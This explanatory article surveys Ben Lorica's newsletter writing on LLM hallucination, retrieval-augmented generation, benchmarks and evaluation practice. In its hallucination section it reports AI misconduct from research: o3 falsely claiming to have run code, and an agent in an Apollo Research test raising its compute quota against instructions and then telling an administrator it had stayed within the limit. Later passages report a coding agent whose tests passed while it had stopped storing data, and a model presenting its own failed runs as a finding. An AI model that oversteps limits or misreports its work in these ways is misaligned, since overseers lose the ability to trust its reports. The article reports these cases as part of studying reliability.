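# Ben Lorica's Gradient Flow writing on LLM evaluation, hallucination and production reliability

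## Ben Lorica, his newsletter and the terms he uses

Ben Lorica is a data scientist who writes Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data, machine learning and AI, and hosts a podcast called the Data Exchange. Since 2023 much of his writing has been about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the problems companies have when they build products on them. An LLM can write a fluent answer that is wrong, and a product that did well in tests can fail once customers use it. Lorica writes about both problems for people who have to release products. In 2023 he addressed "Data and AI teams", and by 2026 his intended readers included anyone who builds, deploys or invests in AI agents.

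He came to the subject through industry and publishing. He had already worked on analytics in finance and retail when TWIML AI interviewed him for its podcast episode *Global AI Trends with Ben Lorica* (2017). At the time, he was chief data scientist at the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, where he was responsible for the content of seven large conferences a year, and he also advised nearly a dozen startups. He chaired the programs of the Strata Data Conference, the O'Reilly Artificial Intelligence Conference and TensorFlow World, and later held a leading role at the data-software company Databricks, according to Gradient Flow's *About* page. As of August 2026, Gradient Flow's *Disclosure* page lists him as co-chair of the AI Conference and the Agent Conference and as Strategic Content Chair for AI at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also lists past seats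 on the McKinsey Technology Council and on a generative AI task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense.

Lorica was podcasting before he started the newsletter. He hosted 136 episodes of the O'Reilly Data Show before starting Gradient Flow's *Data Exchange*, which has run since 2019 and had reached 371 episodes by May 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *The Data Exchange with Ben Lorica*. The newsletter was at first little more than a companion to the podcast. Its early issues ran to between 640 and 880 words and put the latest episodes near the top. Later, essays became more prominent and issues more frequent. Gradient Flow's list of post dates shows an issue about every two weeks through 2023 and 2024, as many as two a week in the spring and summer of 2025, and one a week since that September.

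### How he builds a post

Lorica's Gradient Flow post *Advancing RAG Best Practices and Evaluation Frameworks* shows his usual method. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Lorica begins by saying that he has found RAG very useful in his own work, then summarises two research papers from 2024. The first paper tested the parts of a RAG system individually and in combination. He turns its results into a list of practical steps: decide first whether a question needs retrieval, combine keyword search with search by meaning, re-rank the results, condense them before the model reads them, and train the model on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages so that it learns to tell them apart. The second paper introduced RAGChecker, a tool that breaks an answer into separate claims and checks each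 against a reference text. The post ends by describing what a working team would gain from the tool.

All the measurements in that post come from the two papers. Lorica reports that RAGChecker's scores agree with human judgment better than older metrics do, but he gives no figure and did not run the comparison himself. Elsewhere he draws on conversations rather than papers. Introducing one of his autumn 2026 posts on Gradient Flow's *Newsletter* page, he recalls distilling his "research and conversations" into nine practical rules for AI products. To judge how far to trust a recommendation, a reader therefore has to find out what it is based on. Anyone can look up and repeat a published experiment. A conversation with a founder or a conference speaker may be just as informative, but nobody outside it can check it, and founders and speakers have reasons to describe what worked.

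### What he sells, and where it shows

Lorica earns or may earn money from several activities close to what he writes about. Gradient Flow offers consulting, and he helps run conferences, advises startups and invests in them. His past advisory roles include Determined AI and AimStack, which made software for training models and tracking experiments, so he has worked with vendors in the market he reviews. The newsletter is mostly free. Reletter's directory page for *Gradient Flow* lists only free issues, though in the summer of 2026 Lorica was asking readers to become paid supporters.

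The clearest example of promotion involves Luminos, a company that sells software for managing the legal and compliance risks of AI. *What is an AI Alignment Platform?* (Burt, Schiller and Lorica, 2024) argues that companies manage privacy, security, bias and copyright with separate teams and tools, that this cannot scale, and that the only remedy is a single platform. It presents Luminos.AI, which "we built", as that platform. The piece appeared on the company's site on June 28, 2024, and in Lorica's newsletter on July 11, with a closing line that names the company as its first publisher. Lorica's co-authors, Andrew Burt and Mike Schiller, are the co-founders of Luminos, according to *Luminos*, a page on the site of the investor M13. Lorica's disclosure page lists Luminos.Law among the firms he used to advise. None of this is hidden, but the article is marketing and contains no test of whether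 the platform reduces harm.

Two years later he recommended Luminos again. Gradient Flow's *What Workday, OpenAI, and a German court have in common*, from the summer of 2026, starts from lawsuits and rulings over AI products and argues that ordinary evals (tests of an AI system's outputs) miss the legal and reputational risks of everyday use. The remedy comes from a Luminos whitepaper, which Lorica had discussed with Burt. It recommends checking an advertisement for manipulation by asking a model separate questions about a fake countdown timer, a hidden renewal fee, a bait-and-switch price and so on, rather than asking whether the advertisement is manipulative. Teams should put the questions to more than one model and take the standards from lawyers and compliance staff. Lorica notes that the whitepaper contains no controlled study and that its case rests on the company's own experience,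 but he still finds the case "pretty convincing". He does not mention in the post that he had co-written the company's 2024 article.

Splitting a broad question into narrow ones is sensible, and a product team can learn from the answers what to fix. The claim that it also cuts false alarms is less convincing. If six separate checks each wrongly flag 5% of harmless advertisements, and their errors are independent, about 26% of harmless advertisements will get at least one flag. For the total to improve, each narrow check has to wrongly flag far fewer advertisements than the broad one does. A controlled study would measure whether that happens.

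Lorica also mentions his own conferences in the newsletter. On May 19, 2026, he opened an issue by calling the AI Agent Conference in New York "one of the better events I've attended". This is apparently the Agent Conference that he co-chairs. A post that autumn took its main example from a talk at the AI Conference, his other event. This is less of a concern than the Luminos articles, since the quality of an example doesn't depend on who organised the event.

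### From retrieval to agents

Lorica's early practical advice on LLMs centred on RAG. He published a post of best practices on October 19, 2023 and one on GraphRAG, a variant that draws on a network of linked facts, on May 30, 2024. He later described his earlier guidance as covering how to prepare data, how to split documents into passages, and which models to use for search. The post on the two 2024 papers added a way to check answers claim by claim. In May 2025 he took up hallucination directly and asked whether stronger reasoning makes models less factual. He has also written guides to AI evaluation and to observability, the ability to reconstruct from recorded data what a running system did and why.

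By 2026 the main subject was agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps, choosing actions and using tools. In Gradient Flow's *Your AI agent looks capable. But can it actually finish the job?*, dated May 5, Lorica argued that the reliability of agents depends mainly on their environment and only secondarily on the model. The environment is the set of workflows, checks and controls that a team builds around the model, and he calls this work harness engineering. The article version, *Why Your AI Agents Fail in Production*, places evaluation inside the development process rather than at the end. It cites newer tests such as LongCLI-Bench, which penalizes an agent for breaking something that used to work as well as for failing to finish.

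In the autumn posts, Lorica also questioned the tests themselves. He wrote about a case the computer scientist Ion Stoica had described at the AI Conference, in which a coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The agent's version passed its tests but had stopped storing data. A week after that post, Lorica published a conversation with Leo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, about using mathematical proofs in AI coding. Over three years, Lorica has expanded what he wants teams to check from the passages a system retrieves, to the answer it writes, to whether the job got done.

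The word "alignment" in these posts can mislead readers who know it from AI safety. In *Alignment in AI* (Gradient Flow, March 2023), Lorica used it to mean that an AI system's goals match those of its operators or stakeholders and meet ethical and social standards. In the July 2024 article, Burt and colleagues used it more narrowly, to mean keeping a company's models within the law, regulations and the company's own values. They expressly set aside artificial general intelligence and the values of society at large.

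### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that uses the company's policy documents to answer questions. The leave policy lets employees carry over up to five unused vacation days, which they must use by March 31. An employee asks how many days carry over into next year.

An LLM without access to the documents can draw only on its training data, which includes many other companies' leave policies. It may well answer "ten days" with confidence. That is a **hallucination**, a plausible output that is false or that the source given to the model does not support.

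RAG is the usual remedy. It connects a ready-made LLM to a searchable store of outside text, as Stack Overflow's *Practical tips for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)* (2024) explains. The company's engineers first cut the policy documents into passages, a step known as chunking. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the employee's question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers lie closest, and adds them to the prompt, the text that the LLM receives. Because the prompt now includes the leave rule, the LLM can answer, "Five days, to be used by March 31, according to the leave policy." **Grounding** means tying a model's answer to outside information that someone can check. This answer is **grounded** because the employee can open the policy and read the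 rule.

An answer can meet one half of the definition of hallucination without meeting the other. Suppose the company cut the allowance to three days last month and nobody updated the document. "Five days" is then faithful to the source but false, and the fault lies with whoever maintains the documents. Or suppose the allowance is still five days, but the search returns the travel policy by mistake and the model guesses "five days" anyway. The guess is right, but nothing the model received supports it, and the next guess may be wrong. It is also common for only part of an answer to be supported. If the assistant writes that five days carry over, by March 31, with a manager's approval, the policy supports the first two claims but not the third. Checking each claim separately, as RAGChecker does, catches the invented approval, which a single verdict on the whole answer might miss.

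An **evaluation**, or **eval**, is a repeatable test of the quality, reliability or business effect of an AI system's outputs. An **offline evaluation** is one the company runs before release. Its staff write down fifty typical questions with the answers they expect. This is a **golden dataset**, a small set of representative inputs and expected outputs that the team reruns after every change. Reading fifty answers each time is tedious, so the team may use an **LLM-as-judge**, a second language model that reads the question and scores how well the assistant's answer matches the expected one. In *RAG Evaluation*, Roucher builds a test of this kind with artificially generated questions and argues that changing a RAG system is useless if the team cannot monitor the effect. Suppose the assistant gets 46 of the 50 right, or 92%. An engineer then shortens the passages to make the search faster,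 and the score drops to 41, or 82%. The team finds that the new cut has separated the five-day limit from the March 31 deadline, and the assistant now leaves the deadline out. Without the test, the company would probably have learned this only when an employee complained in April, after the deadline had passed.

A **public leaderboard** ranks models by their scores on shared tests or by users' votes. It can help the company choose an LLM, but none of its tests involve the company's leave policy.

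After release, the company can measure how the assistant does on real questions, which is called **online evaluation**. Real questions are messier than the fifty. A contractor might ask about rules that apply only to employees, or someone might ask about two policies in one sentence. For each conversation the system keeps a **trace**, a structured record of each step in one run: the question, the passages it found, the prompt and the answer. Reviewers draw 100 traces at random from last week and find an unsupported statement in six. Their best estimate of the error rate is 6%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioner's guide, recommends combining a random sample with targeted review, such as reading the conversations that drew complaints. Targeted review finds more faults per hour of reading, but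 reviewers need the random sample to estimate how common faults are.

The traces also give the company **observability**. When the assistant gives a wrong answer about carry-over days, an engineer can see whether the search fetched the wrong passage or the model didn't use the right one, which need different repairs. The traces matter more if the company later turns the assistant into an **agent** that also files the leave request, because it could then quote the policy correctly and still book the wrong week.

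## Hallucination: whether stronger reasoning makes models less factual, and what grounding can do

Lorica argued in *The troubling trade-off every AI team needs to know about* (Gradient Flow, May 1, 2025) that language models built for advanced reasoning often hallucinate more than simpler ones. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them plan and solve problems with many parts. Lorica called the pattern the "Model Reliability Paradox" and described it as a basic trade-off in which developers who push for better reasoning seem to lose some factual accuracy.

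He gave three explanations. A long chain of reasoning has more places to go wrong, and early errors carry over into later steps. Training can reward a confident or elaborate answer even when the answer is uncertain. And training data contains few examples of people admitting ignorance, so a model answers even when it lacks information and makes more claims, both true and false.

Errors compound over a chain of reasoning, but a reasoning model can go back and correct some of them. If a task takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, all 20 succeed only about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20). If the model corrects half its errors, each step in effect succeeds 99% of the time and the whole chain about 82%. If it corrects nine in ten, the chain succeeds about 96% of the time. More steps can even improve an answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,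 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted one. Compounding also doesn't explain why a model gets somebody's birthday wrong, since recalling a date takes very few steps.

Lorica's main evidence was a study of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 by the research lab Transluce. By his account, o3 repeatedly claimed to have run code, analysed data or done calculations on an outside device, none of which it could do. When challenged, it tended to invent technical details to support these claims. Transluce found this more often in OpenAI's o-series reasoning models than in its GPT models. Lorica doesn't report how often it happened or how large the gap was.

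These are false statements about the model's own actions, and they may have a different cause from errors about the world. According to the OpenAI system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report from April 2025, both models had tools such as web browsing and Python and used them while reasoning. A model trained this way might still describe using tools when it has none. If so, the false statements come partly from the tool training and less from reasoning itself. The system card also describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which an agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator that it had stayed within the limit.

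An engineer can check for this kind of falsehood by comparing the model's account with a trace, which lists the tools the model actually called. Fetching documents doesn't help. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another method, still at an early stage, that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut.

### What OpenAI measured in 2025

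The system card also contains the most quoted figures in the argument over reasoning and hallucination. That April, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that the card's section on hallucinations was getting a lot of attention. OpenAI had tested three models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts, and SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers.

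| Test and result | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, correct | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the older o1, and o4-mini three times as often. The table includes only reasoning models, so it can't show that reasoning raises the rate. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. It was less sure about o3, which made more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones. OpenAI said the cause needed more research.

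If both rates are shares of all questions, as the SimpleQA totals suggest, o1 gave neither a correct nor a hallucinated answer to 37% of the PersonQA questions, presumably because it declined to answer, compared with 8% for o3. Per 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, with a net increase of 12 correct answers and 17 hallucinated ones.

That fits the main rival view of the time. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2 and a fellow at Harvard Business School, disputed the idea that smarter models have worse hallucination rates. He said models like o3 hallucinate more because they take "more swings at the plate". Sanders is right that o3 attempts more questions, but a larger share of its answers were also wrong, about 36% against 25% for o1. Some of that increase is to be expected, since the extra questions were probably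 the ones o1 was least sure of. Whatever the reason, the extra false answers are a problem for a company whose customers act on them.

### Guessing as the cause

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, offered a more general explanation. They argued that hallucination comes from ordinary statistics and persists because of how the field grades its models.

The first concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with a seemingly easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. They prove that a model that does badly at sorting must also do badly at writing:

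error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The sorting error is the share of statements the model would misjudge in an even mix of valid and invalid ones. The term δ measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about half a percent. If the model would misjudge 10% of birthday statements, at least about 19% minus δ of the birthday answers it writes must be wrong.

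Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthday questions. This holds even if the text contains no errors and includes some admissions of ignorance. Lorica's third explanation is therefore incomplete at best, because adding examples of "I don't know" would not remove this source of error.

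A model could still learn to hold back from guessing in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape its behaviour. The second part of the argument is that it often doesn't, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned to score well will guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit for admitting ignorance, though perhaps less than for a decent answer containing hallucinations.

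They propose stating a confidence target in the test's instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. The penalty is one point at a target of 50% and nine points at 90%. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above the target.

Applying this to PersonQA reverses the ranking of o3 and o1. Under ordinary grading, o3 scores 59 points and o1 scores 47. If each false answer loses a point, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. The two tie when the penalty is about 0.7 points, so whether o3 was an improvement depends on how much a mistake harms the user. However, OpenAI didn't give the models these instructions, and they might have answered differently if it had.

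This account supports Lorica's second explanation, that training rewards confidence, and makes it more precise. It gives no reason to think reasoning itself is harmful. But it combines a proof with a review of benchmarks, and doesn't measure how much of o3's hallucination came from grading. It also puts rather little blame on the developers, who choose what to train for. Sanders was blunter about their motives in the Axios article: "Accuracy costs money. Being helpful drives adoption."

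### Whether the trade-off still holds

OpenAI's figures are from spring 2025, and o3 and o4-mini are no longer in production, so the figures don't show how the models of late 2026 behave. In their 2026 tutorial *From Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) to Agentic Deep Research*, based on some 2,000 papers, Dong, Sharma and colleagues write that the technology has made models' answers far more reliable, but that models remain prone to hallucination and out-of-date knowledge. They give no rates for particular models and don't compare reasoning models with others. The paradox is best treated as a hypothesis about current models, which a team can test by running the same model at high and low reasoning effort on its own questions.

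Such a test needs two sets of questions, because recalling a fact and summarising a supplied text are different tasks. PersonQA and SimpleQA measure recall. If the model never learned a fact, more reasoning won't produce it, and the best reply is "I don't know". In a summary, the facts are in the text, and the typical errors are misreading one, merging two or adding something plausible. More reasoning might catch these errors, or it might produce more inferences that the text doesn't support. A model could easily do well on one task and badly on the other, so the 33% for o3 is not an estimate of the error rate of a company's assistant that answers from documents.

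There is plenty of evidence, much of it anecdotal, that models newer than the ones Lorica wrote about still hallucinate. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a public experiment in which four Claude models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The models also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

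### Lorica's five safeguards

Lorica thought model developers had to solve part of the problem by training and testing for reasoning and factual accuracy together. In the meantime, he recommended that teams building products limit the subjects on which the model answers and ground it in curated sources, test candidate models for hallucination as well as reasoning, combine several technical checks, send risky or doubtful answers to a person, and keep measuring after release.

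Limiting a system's subject matter helps only if the system can detect questions outside it, such as a contractor's question about employee leave. Curated sources can also go out of date.

Lorica suggests testing for hallucination with an established benchmark such as HaluEval or a custom test on the application's subject. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will change how developers train models as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing. This matters little to a team that is only choosing between finished models. The bigger risk for such a team is relying on a public test that doesn't resemble its product.

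The combined technical checks are the most interesting of the five because their weaknesses differ. One is self-consistency, which means asking the model the same question several times and seeing whether the answers agree. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong, and a consistency check would have caught that. But the ten attempts at counting Ds were all two or three, so a majority vote would have chosen a wrong number. Another check flags low-confidence answers. It works only if confidence tracks accuracy, and post-training can weaken that link. In results that Kalai and colleagues reproduce from OpenAI, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less closely afterwards.

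Vendors also sell filters, and Amazon says its Bedrock Guardrails can block over 75% of hallucinated responses, according to Axios. Adding a check helps most when it works differently from the existing ones. If two filters each caught 75% of hallucinations and their misses were unrelated, about 6% would get past both, but if they missed the same ones, 25% would.

Human review and monitoring can both miss a false answer that the model gives confidently every time. Reviewers won't see it if low confidence or disagreement determines which answers they get, and users won't report it if they believe it.

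### Scoring retrieval and answers separately

Lorica put grounding first among his safeguards and has written far more about it than about the others. In Gradient Flow's *RAG Reimagined*, from June 2025, he called RAG and its variants "foundational" to practical applications that depend on knowledge. Dong and colleagues agree that RAG significantly reduces hallucination but warn that it doesn't eliminate the problem. How much RAG helps in a given product depends on both the search and the answer, either of which can fail independently.

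Suppose a team asks its assistant 100 test questions. For 90 of them the search returns a passage containing the answer, and the model answers 95% of those 90 faithfully. About 86 answers are right. Of the 14 or 15 failures, ten come from retrieval and only four or five from the model. Halving the retrieval failures would raise the total to about 90, whereas halving the unfaithful answers would raise it to about 88. A team that sees only the overall 86% might buy a more expensive model, and even a perfectly faithful one could bring it no further than 90. (The sum assumes that the documents are correct and that the model never guesses right when the search fails.)

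Anyscale, a software company whose engineers Lorica interviewed about RAG in 2023, follows this approach in its guide to building a RAG system. It scores the retrieval for a given question, the answer for a given source, and then the whole system.

The retrieval score has to measure whether passages are informative, not just whether they are relevant. Dong and colleagues report that, surprisingly, the relevance of retrieved passages correlates only weakly with the quality of the final answer. For example, a page headed "Questions about carrying over vacation" that only tells staff to consult the policy is very similar to the employee's question but doesn't help answer it. The answer score can also mislead when there is what researchers call a knowledge conflict, where the passage gives five days but the model answers ten because of its training.

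A third useful score measures what the model does when the search finds nothing. If it admits this in eight of the ten failed cases, users see six or seven wrong answers instead of 14 or 15. Models don't reliably admit this on their own. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading rewards a guess after a failed search, just as it does when there is no search.

Lorica describes two ways to keep a system from answering without evidence. Contextual AI sells a model designed to answer only from the retrieved text, cite it, and decline when the evidence is missing. Researchers at the data company Snowflake told him that training a model this way can't remove hallucination entirely, so they add a second module that checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. This module may be a different type of model, so that it doesn't share the first one's biases. If the text doesn't support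 the answer, the system "fails closed" and reports that it lacks the information. Lorica writes that Contextual AI's approach has proved effective in companies, but he gives no figures for either method, and both accounts come from firms with products to sell.

A checker of this kind also blocks some good answers. If it catches 80% of the bad answers in the example above and wrongly blocks 5% of the good ones, users get about 81 right answers, three wrong ones and 16 refusals for every 100 questions. That is probably worthwhile for questions about leave or medication, but probably not for a tool that suggests films. No checker that compares an answer with its source will detect that the source is out of date.

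### What improves retrieval

Lorica argued in June 2025 that RAG would still be necessary once models could read millions of tokens (word fragments) at a time. Some developers expected otherwise, because a company could then put all its documents into the prompt. But models can overlook details deep inside a long input, and reading 200,000 tokens for every question costs far more than reading the 2,000 that matter. He recommended retrieving first and using the long input for what the search finds. hamel.dev's *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead* reaches the same conclusion, and adds that irrelevant material in a long prompt causes failures that don't show up in simple tests where the model only has to find one planted sentence.

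He also stressed the duller work of extracting text from the documents. If the software scrambles a table of leave allowances, better search won't repair it. Teams then have to choose passage length, search method and ranking, which affect one another. Lorica had warned in 2024 that finding good settings takes computationally demanding experiments. But *An Analysis of Hyper-Parameter Optimization Methods for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) compared five automatic tuning methods on five datasets and found that a team can tune a RAG system efficiently, even with fairly simple strategies for searching the possible settings.

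His view of GraphRAG has changed more. GraphRAG uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose nodes are people, products or documents and whose links are the relationships between them. Gradient Flow's *Charting the Graphical Roadmap to Smarter AI*, from November 2023, explains how a system can find the nodes closest in meaning to the question, collect the passages attached to them, follow the links a few steps further, and put everything it has gathered into the prompt. This can help when no single passage contains the whole answer. For example, answering "Who approves my leave while my manager is away?" may require one record naming the manager and another naming the manager's deputy.

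Lorica was enthusiastic in that post but said he didn't want to oversell a technology still in development. He relied on a conversation with Emil Eifrem of Neo4j, which sells graph databases, for the claim that most companies' data already has enough structure to build a graph. By May 2024 he was more careful. In *Enhancing RAG with Knowledge Graphs*, he and Rao described five designs and the cost of building and updating a graph. They advised teams to get ordinary RAG working first, start with a small graph, and check that it improved results. They knew of very few deployments that produced business value. A year later, Lorica still hadn't heard of many teams using knowledge graphs with RAG.

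In between, he had shifted the emphasis from graphs to structure in general. In October 2024, Gradient Flow's *Structure Is All You Need* described an example from the database company Timescale, in which a language model extracts fields such as date and label from software bug reports. An ordinary database can then list the five most discussed issues of the past month, which a search by similarity of meaning can't do. The same point came up when Lorica interviewed Tom Smoker about GraphRAG for an O'Reilly podcast.

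Other practitioners go further. jxnl.co's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), drawing on ten years in data science, advises against graph databases. It says that companies that adopt them tend to return to PostgreSQL, a conventional database, within four or five years, and that most questions need only one or two steps along the links. The question about the manager's deputy takes two, which PostgreSQL can handle. Jo Kristian Bergum, whose talk hamel.dev summarises, says that even GraphRAG needs no graph database and that a spreadsheet-style file will do. These claims rest on experience rather than measurement, but they agree with what Lorica was hearing.

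By 2025 Lorica had turned to agentic RAG, in which the model decides whether to search, what to search for and whether to search again. Dong and colleagues say this is appealing because a single search fails on questions that need several linked facts and wastes effort on easy ones. But errors still compound over multiple searches. If a question needs three searches and each succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time. An agent that notices each failure and tries once more, with the same odds, would raise that to 97%. If the document is missing or the software has garbled it, however, the second search will fail too.

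## Testing before release: public leaderboards and a team's own test set

Once a team has its retrieval working, it still has to choose a model, and many teams start with a published ranking. In *The AI Model Selection Mistakes You Can’t Afford to Make*, published in Gradient Flow in April 2025, Lorica wrote that he had long valued Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by more than a million user votes on their answers. The leaderboard uses a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A is 1.2 times as strong as B, it wins about 55% of their contests, so a model can rank above another and still lose nearly half the time. The votes also record only which answers people liked, and voters can't know whether a model is right about, for example, how many vacation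 days a particular company lets its staff carry over.

Lorica therefore looks for studies with tasks closer to business use, and most of the post is about one by the telecom company China Unicom. The company tested 22 models, including several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 678 tasks in five categories: text understanding, information extraction, text generation, logical reasoning and task planning. It graded each model from A+ to D in each category and matched the categories to real applications. A business building the assistant that answers from policy documents would look mainly at text understanding and information extraction.

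Models trained for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1, beat standard models by 5.4% on logical reasoning and 3.0% on planning, but trailed them by 2.1% on text understanding and 1.6% on text generation. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so it runs on cheaper hardware, reduced performance by about 2% on average and by 6.5% on logical reasoning. Some small models matched or beat much larger ones.

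Lorica therefore recommended that teams use the grades to find models that are strong in their own kind of application, and pay for a reasoning model only if the task needs one. He also advised them to test quantized versions on their own data and run their own validation on their actual workloads, treating benchmarks as "directional rather than definitive".

The study's limitations are a good reason to follow that last recommendation. If the five categories are about equal in size, each has about 136 tasks, and a 2.1% deficit on text understanding is about three tasks. Lorica gives no margin of error, so a team shouldn't reject reasoning models for its policy assistant on this evidence. The scoring may also have favoured Alibaba's Qwen family. A Qwen model did the automatic scoring, with people checking it, and both of Lorica's examples of a small model beating a larger one, QwQ-32B and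 a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, come from that family. He suggests that the mostly Chinese test data favoured the Qwen model over Meta's Llama, but he doesn't mention the scorer. A company whose policies are in English has reason to discount the result either way.

### Why a high score may not carry over

A model may have been trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Suppose it could answer 70% of a test's questions without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to a tenth of them. Its score rises to 73%, and three points can easily separate first place on a leaderboard from fourth. Training can also inflate scores without developers copying the test. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare some training to teaching a student to the SAT. Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, said on its podcast that a lab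 might buy a training environment that happens to resemble a test the makers have kept hidden.

Selective submission can inflate a score even when the developer runs every test honestly. If a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each score has a standard error of two points, and only the best score is published, that score will on average be about three points too high. Leaderboard readers can't correct for this because they don't see the other nine scores.

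Some tests are also badly made. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had rated one public benchmark as verified and three as flawed in new reviews. Epoch could not reach a verdict on four others because too little information about them had been published.

Even a clean, well-made test may have little in common with the work a team needs done. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those outputs if an employee had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned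 no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

Newer models also fell short. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But in November 2026, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch tried them and four other models on its own work, none met its standard for employees. A test like this can't rank closely matched models, because with 11 tasks, as in the October round, going from complete failure to full marks on one task moves the average by nine points.

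Model rankings also depend on which tasks a test includes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but called it bad at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). An overall score can hide such differences within one index. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index when it came out, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering part. A team choosing a coding model by the overall score would have picked the weaker one.

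### What benchmarks can still tell a team

Burnham thinks people expect too much of benchmarks and then blame them for falling short. On Epoch AI's podcast, he argued that a high score is good evidence that a model can do tasks like the ones in the test, unless it trained on the answers. A model that does well on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, can answer other self-contained science questions of that kind, but the score doesn't measure how much the model helps a working scientist. He also defended benchmarks that models have nearly maxed out, because it is useful to know that models can now do a whole class of tasks.

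His colleague Tom Adamczewski agreed that benchmarks remain useful but was less comfortable with this defence, because nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. In 2020, he would have expected models that could answer half of GPQA's questions to affect the economy far more than they did. He suspects that long, messy jobs are inherently hard to turn into a test.

Two tests of paid work support both of them. In OpenAI's GDPval, which Burnham described as close to saturated, the model receives the documents and must produce a finished file. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects, such as architecture and video animation, and human judges decide whether a client would accept the result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out, and Claude Fable 5,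 since superseded, later reached 15.8%. Models have improved on both tests, but a team that knew only a model's GDPval score would badly overestimate its performance on the freelance projects.

The policy assistant's job is closer to the self-contained kind. It receives a question and a few passages and writes a short answer, so public scores for reading comprehension should predict its performance better than they predict performance on Epoch's research work. They still don't cover the company's search system, prompt or documents. The company can use public scores to cut twenty candidate models to three or four, but it needs its own test to choose among those.

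### Building the test set

In Gradient Flow's *The Complete Guide to AI Evaluation* (2025), Lorica explained how to build a team's own test set. An evaluation needs a defined task, a representative dataset and a scorer. For the policy assistant, the task is to answer staff questions from the current policies, cite the rule, and say when the policies don't cover the question. The dataset is a list of questions with expected answers. The scorer, which may be a few lines of code, another model or a person, determines whether an answer passes.

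Lorica suggests that a senior engineer start by spending one day building a golden dataset from 10 to 20 real user interactions, with the expected output for each. An unreleased HR assistant has no users yet, but the team could instead use employees' questions about leave from the HR department's inbox, which probably holds a year of them.

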